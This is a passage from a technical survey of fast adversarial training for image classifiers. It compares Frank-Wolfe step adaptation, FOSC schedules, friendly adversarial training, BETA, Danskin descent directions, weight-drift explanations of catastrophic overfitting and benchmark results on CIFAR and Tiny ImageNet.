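Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, let the attack itself indicate how many steps it needs. They replace PGD with the Frank-Wolfe method, a classic algorithm for optimisation under constraints. It moves part of the way towards the point that the linear approximation favours, and under a maximum-norm budget that point is always an FGSM perturbation:

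δ ← (1 − γ)·δ + γ·ε·sign(∇L(x + δ))

After k steps, the next step uses the weight γ = c/(c + k), where c is a constant greater than 1. The first step therefore has γ = 1 and is an ordinary FGSM step. Each new perturbation is a weighted average of the old one and a new sign vector, so it stays within the budget and needs no clipping.

After any number of steps, the perturbation is a weighted average of the gradient signs met along the way, multiplied by ε. If a pixel value's gradient always had the same sign, that value has moved by the full ε. If the sign changed, the contributions partly cancel and the value has moved less. The Euclidean length of the perturbation therefore measures how far the gradients along the path agreed. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts divide it by the largest possible length, ε√d for an image with d pixel values, and call the result the distortion. In general,

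distortion = √(1 − 2·Σ aᵢaⱼ(1 − cos βᵢⱼ))

where the sum runs over all pairs of steps, the a's are the weights in the average, and βᵢⱼ is the angle between the two sign vectors. For a two-step attack with c = 2, this simplifies to √(1 − 8s/9), where s is the share of pixel values whose gradient changed sign between the steps. If 10% of the signs change, the distortion is 0.95. If 30% change, it is 0.86.

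In the two-pixel example, the first step goes to (1, 1). The gradient there is (−2, 0.2), so one sign has changed. The second step goes to (−1/3, 1), with a distortion of 0.75, a low value that correctly indicates that FGSM's direction was unreliable. The loss at that point is no better than after FGSM. The third step reaches (1/3, 1), which happens to be the exact optimum.

PGD's perturbations do not show whether the gradients at different steps agreed. With a large enough step, clipping leaves every pixel value at the edge of the budget either way.

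On CIFAR-10, Frank-Wolfe attacks had nearly the maximum distortion against adversarially trained networks and clearly less against ordinarily trained ones. During FGSM training at 8/255, distortion fell together with robust accuracy when the network collapsed. The drop was visible even with a two-step attack, although that attack fooled the network on only 16% of images. Distortion is closely related to gradient alignment, which Tsiligkaridis and Roberts concede may distinguish collapsed networks from sound ones slightly better.

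They also prove that when distortion is high, a many-step perturbation must be close to the single-step one, so further steps would be wasted. However, the bound is loose: for ten steps and a distortion of 0.95, it allows the two perturbations to differ by 94% of the FGSM perturbation's length. The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee that skipping the further steps loses nothing.

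FW-Adapt runs a two-step attack on the first few batches of each epoch and measures the average distortion. If the distortion is above a threshold, the rest of the epoch uses half as many attack steps as the previous epoch. If it is below, the rest of the epoch uses two more, up to a maximum of 15. The number of steps tended to rise during training because distortion slowly fell as the network became more robust.

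These are results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for networks that started from ordinary training and then trained adversarially for 30 epochs:

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 78.4% | 36.0% | 11.1 |
| Search along the step, 2 checkpoints | 84.0% | 39.7% | 13.9 |
| FW-Adapt, threshold 0.865 | 83.3% | 41.8% | 11.5 |
| PGD-2 | 83.4% | 44.1% | 15.3 |
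| FW-Adapt, threshold 0.900 | 82.3% | 45.1% | 16.9 |
| PGD-5 | 82.5% | 45.5% | 28.3 |
| PGD-10 | 82.3% | 45.4% | 49.8 |

With the higher threshold, FW-Adapt comes within 0.3 points of PGD-10 in a third of the time. It beats PGD-2 by only one point and takes 10% longer. On CIFAR-100, PGD-2 is slightly ahead, with 22.0% against 21.6% in almost the same time. FW-Adapt is more useful at 16/255, where two steps are often too few. There, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 24.8% for PGD-2 training, 29.6% for FW-Adapt and 30.6% for PGD-5.

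The threshold also needs tuning. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tried 15 values for each budget and found that the best was about 0.90 at 8/255 and 0.88 at 16/255. With the same fixed number of steps, Frank-Wolfe training gave about the same robustness as PGD training, so the gain comes from choosing the number of steps rather than from a stronger attack.

### Weak attacks at the start of training

Wang's group also asked when during training an accurate attack is needed. To measure accuracy they used a criterion called FOSC (first-order stationary condition):

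FOSC = ε·‖g‖₁ − δ·g

Here δ is the current perturbation and g is the gradient at that point. FOSC is the largest further increase in the loss that the linear approximation predicts within the budget. It is never negative, and it is zero when the approximation predicts no further increase. In the two-pixel example, it is 4.0 at FGSM's end point, 0.19 at PGD's and 0 at the optimum.

An FOSC of zero does not prove that the attack has found the highest loss. In the variant of the example that ends in −d₁·d₂, FOSC is zero at the optimum (1, −1), where the gain is 1.8, but also at (−1, 1), where the gain is 0.2. FOSC also shrinks whenever the gradient does, even if only because the loss surface is flat. On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, though, FOSC tracked attack strength well, and the network was less accurate on groups of perturbed images with lower FOSC.

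FOSC was lowest early in training, so PGD solved the inner maximisation best when the network had learned little. Wang and colleagues suspected this was harmful, so they replaced PGD with plain FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust.

Their full method turns this into a schedule. PGD keeps its fixed step size but stops working on an image as soon as its FOSC falls below a limit, which decreases over the epochs:

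limit at epoch t = max(0.5 − 0.5·t/100, 0)

At epoch 50, the attack stops once FOSC falls to 0.25. For the last 20 epochs, the threshold is zero, so PGD normally runs for all ten steps.

On an eight-layer network, the schedule raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 40.0% to 42.4% and clean accuracy from 66.3% to 72.2%. Starting with a weak attack helped this small network learn the task, and the resulting rise in clean accuracy accounts for the robust gain. The schedule did not make correct predictions harder to overturn. Of the images that each network classified correctly without an attack, about 60% stayed correct under attack after ordinary PGD training and 59% after the schedule.

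Wang and colleagues conjecture, along similar lines, that very hard examples early in training may keep a network from learning useful features. Their convergence theorem does not explain the benefit. It assumes that the loss is strongly concave within the budget, and its bound improves as the attack becomes more accurate, which if anything favours a strong attack throughout training.

*Amata* (2020) uses the same observation to reduce training time. If good solutions to the inner maximisation are unnecessary early in training, some of the early attack steps are wasted computation, so *Amata* varies the number of steps as training proceeds.

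### Stopping soon after the label flips

A schedule weakens the attack on every image at once. Friendly adversarial training, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed, weakens it only where it has already succeeded. PGD runs until the network misclassifies the image, takes τ more steps and stops. If the network never misclassifies the image, PGD runs for all its steps, typically ten. (This stops the attack early, unlike the early stopping of training described before.)

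Suppose an image has a margin of 2/255 and an attack takes ten steps of 0.8/255 straight toward the boundary. The label flips at the third step, 2.4/255 from the original. With τ = 1, the training example lies at 3.2/255, while ordinary PGD would continue to 8/255. The rule resembles training at the decision boundary, but it checks the predicted label after each step instead of estimating the margin separately.

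Zhang and colleagues justify stopping the attack when the network's prediction flips by pointing to a problem they call cross-over mixture. A full-strength attack can move an image so far into another class's region that it lies among that class's own images. The network must then give different labels to inputs it can hardly distinguish. In a small network they trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the two classes' activations in one of the last layers were clearly separate for clean images, heavily mixed for 20-step PGD examples, and much less mixed when the attack stopped at the flip.

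They also point out that attackers look for perturbations that confidently fool the network, not for those with the highest possible loss. Robust accuracy counts every error equally, so raising the loss on an image the network already misclassifies does not bring the training objective any closer to robust accuracy. However, this argument concerns the current network, and a larger perturbation can still be useful if the next update moves the decision boundary past the smaller one.

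In the experiments with τ, clean accuracy kept falling as τ rose, while robust accuracy rose at first and then levelled off at around τ = 2. A little overshoot therefore improved robustness, but continuing to full strength lowered clean accuracy further for little further gain in robustness.

Zhang and colleagues compared their networks with published results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, all tested at 8/255:

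| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed PGD (Mądry's group) | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| More PGD steps over time | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| FOSC schedule | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Friendly, training budget 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, training budget 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

At the usual budget, stopping the attack early raised clean accuracy by two points and did not change robustness. It also saved computation, because the attack needed fewer than ten gradients for most of training. The average number of steps rose as the network became more robust, so the attack grew stronger without a schedule.

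The robust gain of up to four points appeared only when Zhang's group doubled the training budget. Their attack is not simply weaker than Mądry's, because it perturbs images that are hard to get misclassified by up to 16/255 and those that are quickly misclassified by only a little. On a ResNet-18, the robust accuracy of ordinary PGD training dropped sharply once the training budget exceeded about 15/255, but that of friendly training with τ = 0 or 1 did not.

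The baseline figures come from earlier papers, which weakens the comparison because the group did not retrain those networks under its own schedule. The gain also disappeared with a stronger baseline, TRADES. Adding early stopping to TRADES, with the robustness term at its usual weight, raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 86.6% but lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 56.6% to 56.0%. With a training budget of 16/255, clean accuracy was 84.4% and accuracy under PGD-20 was 57.1%. These differences are small and look like an ordinary trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

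### Weak by design and weak by failure

These methods succeed with attacks that are weak for a different reason than the attacks that ruined the network in catastrophic overfitting. Their success therefore only seems to contradict those failures and the case for line search and learned optimisers.

Friendly training checks the predicted label at every step and stops early only when an example fools the current network. Images that are still classified correctly get the full-strength attack. A collapsed FGSM attack instead produces examples that the network classifies correctly, even though others within the budget would fool it. One-step DeepFool training, like friendly training, aimed just past the decision boundary, but it never checked whether its examples had crossed it, and it collapsed when its steps became too short.

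The FOSC schedule has no such check, but it returns the attack to full strength before training ends. Wang's preliminary experiment used FGSM only for the first 20 epochs, and the collapse in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run came after epoch 20.

A training attack therefore has to be able to find harmful perturbations whenever they exist, and a better step size helps it do so, but the attack does not always have to return the most harmful one. A stronger search is better, and so are stronger attacks in the later stages of training. For images that the network already misclassifies, and for networks that have learned little, extra strength mostly lowers clean accuracy.

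### Learning the attack settings

All of these schedules have constants that someone must choose, such as τ, the distortion threshold or the rate at which the FOSC limit falls. Two methods learn the settings during training instead.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Overfitting or Underfitting?* that adversarial training rewards a network for weakening the attack it is trained on. Every weight update lowers the loss on the perturbed images, and nothing in the procedure keeps the attack strong. They tested this by measuring the strength of FGSM perturbations on a separate network. The perturbations grew stronger at first, then dropped to the level of random noise at epoch 21, when robust accuracy fell to zero. The gap in loss between PGD-5 and PGD-20 also widened during PGD-5 training, so multi-step attacks weaken too, though more slowly.

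Their remedy is to learn the attack's step size and each image's starting perturbation by gradient ascent while the network trains by gradient descent. This largely prevented FGSM's collapse, even with a single perturbation at the input. The full method, APART, also perturbs the input of every residual block and learns a separate step size for each. One backward pass supplies the gradients for all the blocks, so an epoch took 29 seconds, compared with 20 for random-start FGSM and 133 for PGD-10.

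On CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18, APART reached 49.3% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.4% for PGD-10 training and 46.1% for random-start FGSM. With a Wide ResNet, it reached 51.1%, compared with 47.1% for PGD-10, but its clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower. APART's gains may not come from the step sizes alone, since it also reuses perturbations between epochs, as ATTA does. A ten-step version of ATTA reached 54.3% on the Wide ResNet, though it took more than four times as long as APART.

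In *LAS-AT*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use a second network to choose the attack parameters. They call a combination of these parameters an attack strategy, and argue that a fixed strategy limits robustness, while hand-made schedules need expertise and bring little improvement. The strategy network produces the parameters, PGD uses them to create adversarial examples, and the target network trains on those examples. Unlike Xiong and Hsieh's optimiser, which computes every change to every pixel value itself, the strategy network only sets the parameters of an ordinary attack. This makes it a learned counterpart to the schedules of Wang's and Zhang's groups.

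## Explanations that locate the fault outside the attack

LAS-AT and the other methods described so far change how the training attack searches for a perturbation. Other researchers have argued that a better search is not enough, because the fault lies in how training updates the weights, in the loss that the attack maximises, or in a drift of the weights that barely changes the training loss.

### Several perturbations that are equally bad

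Adversarial training updates the weights using the loss gradient at the single perturbation the attack returns. Mądry and colleagues justified this with a corollary of Danskin's theorem. Under the corollary, a small step against the gradient lowers the worst-case loss if the perturbation is an exact maximiser and the gradient there is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false because it can fail when several perturbations attain the maximum loss.

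Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a set of lecture slides by one of the paper's co-authors, gives a counterexample with a single weight θ and a perturbation δ between −1 and 1:

L(θ, δ) = θ·δ

The worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and an update of size s moves the weight to −s. The loss at δ = 1 falls to −s, but the loss at δ = −1 rises to s, so the worst-case loss goes up however small the learning rate is.

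In this example, θ = 0 is already the best possible weight, so no update could have lowered the worst-case loss. But the same thing can happen where improvement is possible. For example, a network with two weights might have two equally bad perturbations, whose loss gradients with respect to the weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Moving the weights by −s·(1, 2) lowers the loss at the first perturbation by 5s but raises it at the second by 3s. Moving them by −s·(1, 0) instead would lower both losses by s.

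Danskin's theorem, correctly applied, covers this case. The rate at which the worst-case loss changes in any direction is the largest of the rates at the individual maximisers, whereas the corollary considers only one maximiser. Latorre's group therefore proposes Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes several adversarial examples and combines their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi looks for the best weighted average of these gradients. In the two-weight example, equal weights give (1, 0), the direction that lowers both losses.

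Exact ties are probably rare in deep networks, but near ties are not. Cevher's slides show that perturbations optimised from different starting points remain far apart but have similar losses. With a near tie, whether an update lowers the worst-case loss can depend on its size. If the first perturbation's loss is higher by 0.03, the update −s·(1, 2) still lowers the worst-case loss as long as s is below 0.01.

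The best reply is that training can succeed even if some updates raise the worst-case loss. After the first update in the two-weight example, an accurate attack would return the second perturbation, and the next update would be −s·(1, −2). Together the two updates move the weights by −2s·(1, 0) and lower both losses by 2s, though by a less direct path than DDi's.

This reply has some theoretical support. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the weights, in which the gradient at any exact maximiser is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. Subgradients generalise gradients to functions with kinks, and subgradient methods can converge without improving at every step. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the result to many losses that are neither convex nor smooth, but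 warns that a perturbation that is not a maximiser can give a gradient of zero and halt training, so the reply makes an accurate attack more important. In Cevher's example, training halts in this way at θ = 1 if the attack returns δ = 0 instead of δ = 1.

The experiments do not show that relying on the false corollary makes networks much less robust in practice. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that, on CIFAR-10, DDi increased robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. These networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using the current batch's statistics. With ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, which the researchers say current theory cannot explain. Cevher suggests that DDi might help against catastrophic overfitting after more tuning, but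 the slides include no test of this.

*AT-Field* (2026) finds a related conflict, but between training images rather than perturbations. Updates from different batches can counteract each other in cycles, so even the training loss may not converge.

### A loss that does not count errors

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to what the attack maximises. Robust accuracy only counts errors and has no useful gradient, so training uses the cross-entropy loss instead, which is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the classification error. Minimising this bound is a sound way to reduce errors, but the attack can raise it without causing any errors.

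Their first example compares two possible outputs of a ten-class classifier. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 11%, one wrong class 9% and the other eight classes 10% each. The prediction is still correct, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51%, which makes the prediction wrong but gives a cross-entropy of only 0.71. Maximising cross-entropy therefore selects the first perturbation.

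They also construct a complete attack problem with three classes. The classifier computes the scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁), the image is the point (0, −1), and the first class is correct. The attack may move the point a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

| What the attack maximises | Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | Correct |
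| Wrong score minus correct score | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | Wrong |

The first row is the exact maximum of the cross-entropy, so no change to the step size or search direction would make it a successful attack.

Robey's group therefore proposes BETA, short for "best targeted attack". For each wrong class, BETA searches for the perturbation that maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, and returns the one with the largest difference. Some perturbation within the budget causes an error if the true maximum of this difference is positive, and none does if it is negative. This difference is the quantity M from the theory of MMA training, where M = 0 marks the decision boundary.

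In BETA training, the network still minimises cross-entropy, but at the perturbation BETA found. The attack and the network therefore optimise different objectives, so training is no longer a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The researchers also describe a smoothed version that trains on the perturbations for all wrong classes and gives more weight to those with larger score differences. Like DDi, it combines gradients from several perturbations.

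With ten classes, the mismatch between cross-entropy and errors can mislead the attack only when the maximum cross-entropy lies between ln 2 (0.69) and ln 10 (2.30). Above ln 10, the correct class has a probability below 10%, so some other class has a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. Below ln 2, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is correct. The three-class example also depends on the Euclidean budget. If each coordinate could move by up to 0.57 independently, maximising cross-entropy would find the error too.

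BETA's guarantee also requires the exact maximum, while the actual attack takes a limited number of gradient steps. Even so, on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, robust accuracy under BETA with 30 steps was only 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than under AutoAttack, and BETA took about a fifth of the time. However, the version of Auto-PGD in AutoAttack that targets one wrong class at a time, also with 30 steps, was at least as strong as BETA on all nine. The comparison supports attacking one class at a time, but it doesn't show that BETA is better than existing attacks that do so.

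Robey and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table compares each run's best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation images, with its final one:

| Training method | Clean, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, final | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 47.8% | 42.9% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
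| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA's main advantage is that it avoids robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robustness on test images late in training. PGD training lost 6.5 points under PGD-40 after its best checkpoint, while ten-step BETA training lost 0.2. If training stops at the best checkpoint, though, ten-step BETA and PGD-10 are almost equally robust under Auto-PGD. BETA also takes far more computation, as Robey's group acknowledges, because it needs a gradient for each of the nine wrong classes at every step, while PGD needs only one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, describes BETA training's robustness as "competitive".

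Some researchers argue that training on the wrong objective causes robust overfitting. This explanation is incomplete, because an attack that fails to find errors should leave the network vulnerable on its training images too. Yet networks with robust overfitting can do well on those images. One example is the network that Kim's group trained with its checkpoint search.

The choice of loss explains even less about catastrophic overfitting. Once a network has collapsed, PGD finds errors on nearly every image by maximising the same cross-entropy loss as FGSM, so FGSM fails because it does not maximise that loss. In experiments by Robey's group, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 42.6% at its best checkpoint to 1.5% at the end of training.

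### Weights that drift while the training loss stays flat

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looks for the cause of the collapse in the network's weights. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, following the protocol of an existing benchmark, and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches. One was the current weights θ. The other was their exponential moving average θ̄, which changes slowly:

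θ̄ ← 0.9995·θ̄ + 0.0005·θ

Most of the collapse took place between two consecutive checkpoints:

| Measurement | Current weights, before | Current weights, 100 batches later | Averaged weights, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

Over the same 100 batches, the clean accuracy of the current weights rose from 73% to 80%, so an ordinary training log would have recorded an improvement.

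Pan then tested the weights on the straight line between the two sets:

θ̄ + t·(θ − θ̄), with t from 0 to 1

At each point, Pan reran the training attack and measured the training loss and the accuracy under PGD-10. For the six pairs of weights saved after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its starting value along the line, and the steepest part of the fall began at around t = 0.6 to 0.8. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end.

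Pan concludes that the weights drifted in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training did not correct them. On this account, the network did not find a better solution to its training problem, which challenges the view that it collapses because weakening the attack is an easy way to lower its training loss.

The 7.5% range may make the loss look flatter than it was. The protocol uses label smoothing, which trains the network towards less confident predictions. With a smoothing value of 0.4 spread evenly over ten classes, the target is 64% for the correct class and 4% for each of the others. A network that matches these targets exactly still has a loss of 1.44, and one that gives every class 10% has a loss of 2.30. If the loss on Pan's line was about 1.9, then 7.5% of it is 0.14, or a sixth of the distance between 1.44 and 2.30.

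The training loss also fails to reflect the change, but only because it is computed on FGSM examples. An accurate attack would have found harmful perturbations at the collapsed end of the line, and the loss would have risen as robustness fell. On this reading, Pan's test shows how the attack's failure appears in weight space and does not indicate a separate cause.

In runs measured every 50 batches, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. This order does not settle whether the fault lies outside the attack either, because we would expect the same order if FGSM's failing direction caused the collapse.

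The averaged weights would probably have survived these 100 batches whatever caused the collapse, because 100 updates replace only about 5% of the average. Their long-term behaviour is more informative. In 11 benchmark runs on CIFAR-10 in which the current weights collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and never collapsed in the other seven. But on CIFAR-100, they eventually collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

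Pan explains the average's resistance with an informal argument that random drift cancels out over time, but this does not quite work. If the weights take random steps, the average step approaches zero, but the average position keeps spreading, with about a third of the variance of the current position. Averaging therefore delays and reduces random drift without removing it.

### Resetting the weights to their average

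Pan's remedy is to measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images after every epoch. If accuracy has fallen more than eight points below its best value, the averaged weights replace the current ones and training continues. Pan calls this a guard and combines it with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

With the guard, this method averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 over four runs, none of which collapsed. Without the guard, two of four runs collapsed to about 7.5%, and the other two averaged 50.67%. The high accuracy therefore comes from the underlying training method, and the purpose of the guard is to prevent collapse. Four successful runs are too few to show that it always does. Pan calculates that they are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

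A reset occurred in only one of the four guarded runs. One random seed that had collapsed without the guard finished normally with it, but no reset took place, so the guard does not explain that result. The best evidence comes from repeating the run that did need resets. It reached 50.61% under AutoAttack with a threshold of eight points, but ended at 7.94% with a threshold of ten, where the first reset came one epoch later, after the average had already deteriorated. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without detecting a fall in robustness, gave 49.99%.

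Resetting to the averaged weights early enough can therefore save a run, but this does not show why the run was failing. Returning to robust weights and continuing with different batches could help under either explanation. Pan does not report resetting to an ordinary checkpoint from a few epochs earlier, which would show whether the averaging matters.

With the guard, plain FGSM training reached 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, no better than using the averaged weights of an ordinary FGSM run. When Pan removed the limit on the number of resets, the guard triggered 68 times in 100 epochs. A variant that continuously pulled the weights towards their average ended at 0%.

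Pan's explanation is that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, which moves the averaged weights along with the current ones. But an attack-based explanation predicts such a bias. As Li's group argued, each update rewards the network for weakening the attack, so the updates should keep pushing in the same harmful direction. Pan's most detailed evidence for drift without a persistent bias, the 100-batch checkpoints, also comes from plain FGSM training, where Pan says such a bias exists.

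### An experiment to separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that switching from FGSM to PGD just before the collapse would prevent it, since an accurate attack would also make the training loss sensitive to the drift. The experiment would therefore not show which account is correct.

A better experiment would keep FGSM and vary the randomness of the updates. Many copies of a network would start from the same checkpoint, several hundred batches before the collapse and before the FGSM and PGD directions begin to diverge. Some copies would train on ordinary batches in different random orders. Others would use the same learning rate but average the gradient over 16 batches for each update, which cuts the variance of the updates by a factor of 16 and leaves their mean unchanged.

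If the collapse is a random drift, the copies should move in different directions and collapse at different times, and those whose updates are less random should collapse much later or not at all. If training on weak perturbations pushes the network towards collapse, all the copies should move in a similar direction and collapse after about the same number of updates. A second check is to measure the average training gradient along that direction before the collapse, which should be near zero if the drift is random.

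Some of Pan's results suggest that the collapse in plain FGSM training has a systematic cause. It came between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds, although the shared learning-rate schedule might explain the timing. The images also lost their robustness in a partly predictable order. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to be images that the network had classified by the smallest score differences. A separately trained network lost its robustness in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48. This ordering counts against the claim by Teymourian's group that a collapse affects all images at once, and it gives some support to methods that treat vulnerable images differently.

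## How much robustness each remedy recovers

These remedies cannot be ranked by comparing scores from different papers, because differences in networks, schedules and stopping points can easily outweigh the difference between two methods. For example, networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 using FGSM with a random start scored 43.0% under AutoAttack in tests by Huang's group, 36.0% in tests by Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, and 0.0% after 200-epoch runs by Kim's group.

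Two 2026 studies compare many training methods under the same conditions. One covers more than twenty methods but only one adaptive step size, Kim's group's search along the attack direction. The other adds ATAS and SORA, but SORA's developers ran it.

### One protocol for more than twenty methods

For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented all the methods in one code base. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, for 100 epochs with three random seeds. Every method used the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation, and none could use extra training images. Nearly all the results use weight averaging, with the same decay rate (0.9995) as in Pan's study of weight drift.

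The table shows a selection of the CIFAR-10 results. NuAT adds a penalty on differences between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images, and LIET removes label information during training. Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET, so its score is not an independent test. The last column but one gives the share of the gap between plain FGSM and weight-averaged PGD that a method closes:

share = (score − 37.28) / (50.49 − 37.28)

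| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Share of gap | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 0% | 33 |
| Search along the step | 84.8% | 38.33% ± 1.55 | 8% | 35 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 44% | 32 |
| Abnormal-example penalty | 77.7% | 47.38% ± 0.18 | 76% | 31 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 79% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 81% | 94 |
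| LIET | 80.7% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 96% | 43 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 97% | 49 |
| PGD, no weight averaging | 85.4% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 53% | 116 |
| PGD, weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 100% | 117 |

N-FGSM closes about four fifths of the gap in slightly more than a quarter of PGD's training time. GradAlign scores 0.2 points higher than N-FGSM, which is within the variation between seeds, and takes almost three times as long to train.

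Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on whether the PGD baseline also uses weight averaging. N-FGSM with averaging beats PGD without it by 3.4 points. When both use it, no single-step method beats PGD on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and on Tiny ImageNet only LIET does, by 0.11 points. Averaging adds 6.2 points to PGD's score on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the random start adds to FGSM's. A paper that uses weight averaging for its own method but not for the baseline can therefore report a large gain that does not come from the attack.

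### Why plain FGSM does not score zero

Plain FGSM training at 8/255 usually ends with no robustness at all. FGSM still reaches 37.28% here because Pan and Yao test the most robust checkpoint from training instead of the final network. They choose it by measuring PGD-10 accuracy during training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images set aside from the training set. If a run collapses, they test a network from before the collapse, or one whose averaged weights stayed robust after it.

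In Pan's weight-drift runs, which used the same weight averaging, plain FGSM collapsed around epoch 20. A checkpoint from that stage has had only a fifth of its training, which would explain FGSM's low clean accuracy of 69.2%. Wong's group saw similarly low clean accuracy when it stopped FGSM training early to avoid collapse.

The random start's large standard deviation probably has the same cause. Two runs at about 46% and one at about 37% would give a mean of 43.09% and a standard deviation of 5.33. The clean accuracies fit the same pattern, with two runs at about 80% and one at about 72%. So one run may have collapsed early and kept a checkpoint no better than plain FGSM's, while the other two collapsed late or not at all. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a late collapse with this method, at epoch 91, also with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.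 In that run, the attack began to correct most of the network's misclassifications, so choosing the checkpoint by accuracy under FGSM would have favoured the collapsed network.

The share of the gap that N-FGSM closes depends heavily on the FGSM baseline. It closes 79% of the gap between averaged PGD and FGSM stopped at a well-chosen point. Without that safeguard, FGSM can collapse, usually to 0% robust accuracy, and measured from 0%, N-FGSM would recover 95% of averaged PGD's robust accuracy. Choosing the stopping point by running PGD-10 on 1,000 images after every epoch would add only about a tenth to the gradient computations of FGSM training.

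Selecting checkpoints by their accuracy under PGD-10 can also pick a network that isn't robust. ELLE, the penalty on departures from local linearity, averaged 50.7% under PGD-10 but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3. That fits two runs at about 47% under AutoAttack and one at about 3%. The failed network must still have scored well under PGD-10, because the selection rule chose it. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 score favours any checkpoint on which PGD-10 happens to work badly.

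This may also have affected the search along the step. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy dropped 13 points, from 51.5% under PGD-50 to 38.3% under AutoAttack, compared with less than two points in the runs by Kim's group. The other methods in the benchmark, except ELLE, lost between 2 and 6 points.

### The same remedies on harder datasets

The gap between FGSM and averaged PGD is 10.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 points on Tiny ImageNet, the other two datasets.

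| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 44% | 47% | 30% |
| N-FGSM | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| GradAlign | 81% | 85% | 61% |
| LIET | 96% | 97% | 102% |
| NuAT | 97% | −21% | −95% |
| Search along the step | 8% | 21% | −60% |

A negative share means the method was less robust than plain FGSM. The Tiny ImageNet column is the least certain because FGSM's score there varied by 3.8 points between seeds.

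N-FGSM closes almost the same share of the gap on all three datasets. GradAlign falls behind on Tiny ImageNet, where it also took ten hours to train, compared with eight for PGD and just over two for N-FGSM. GradAlign's main advantage over PGD had been its shorter training time.

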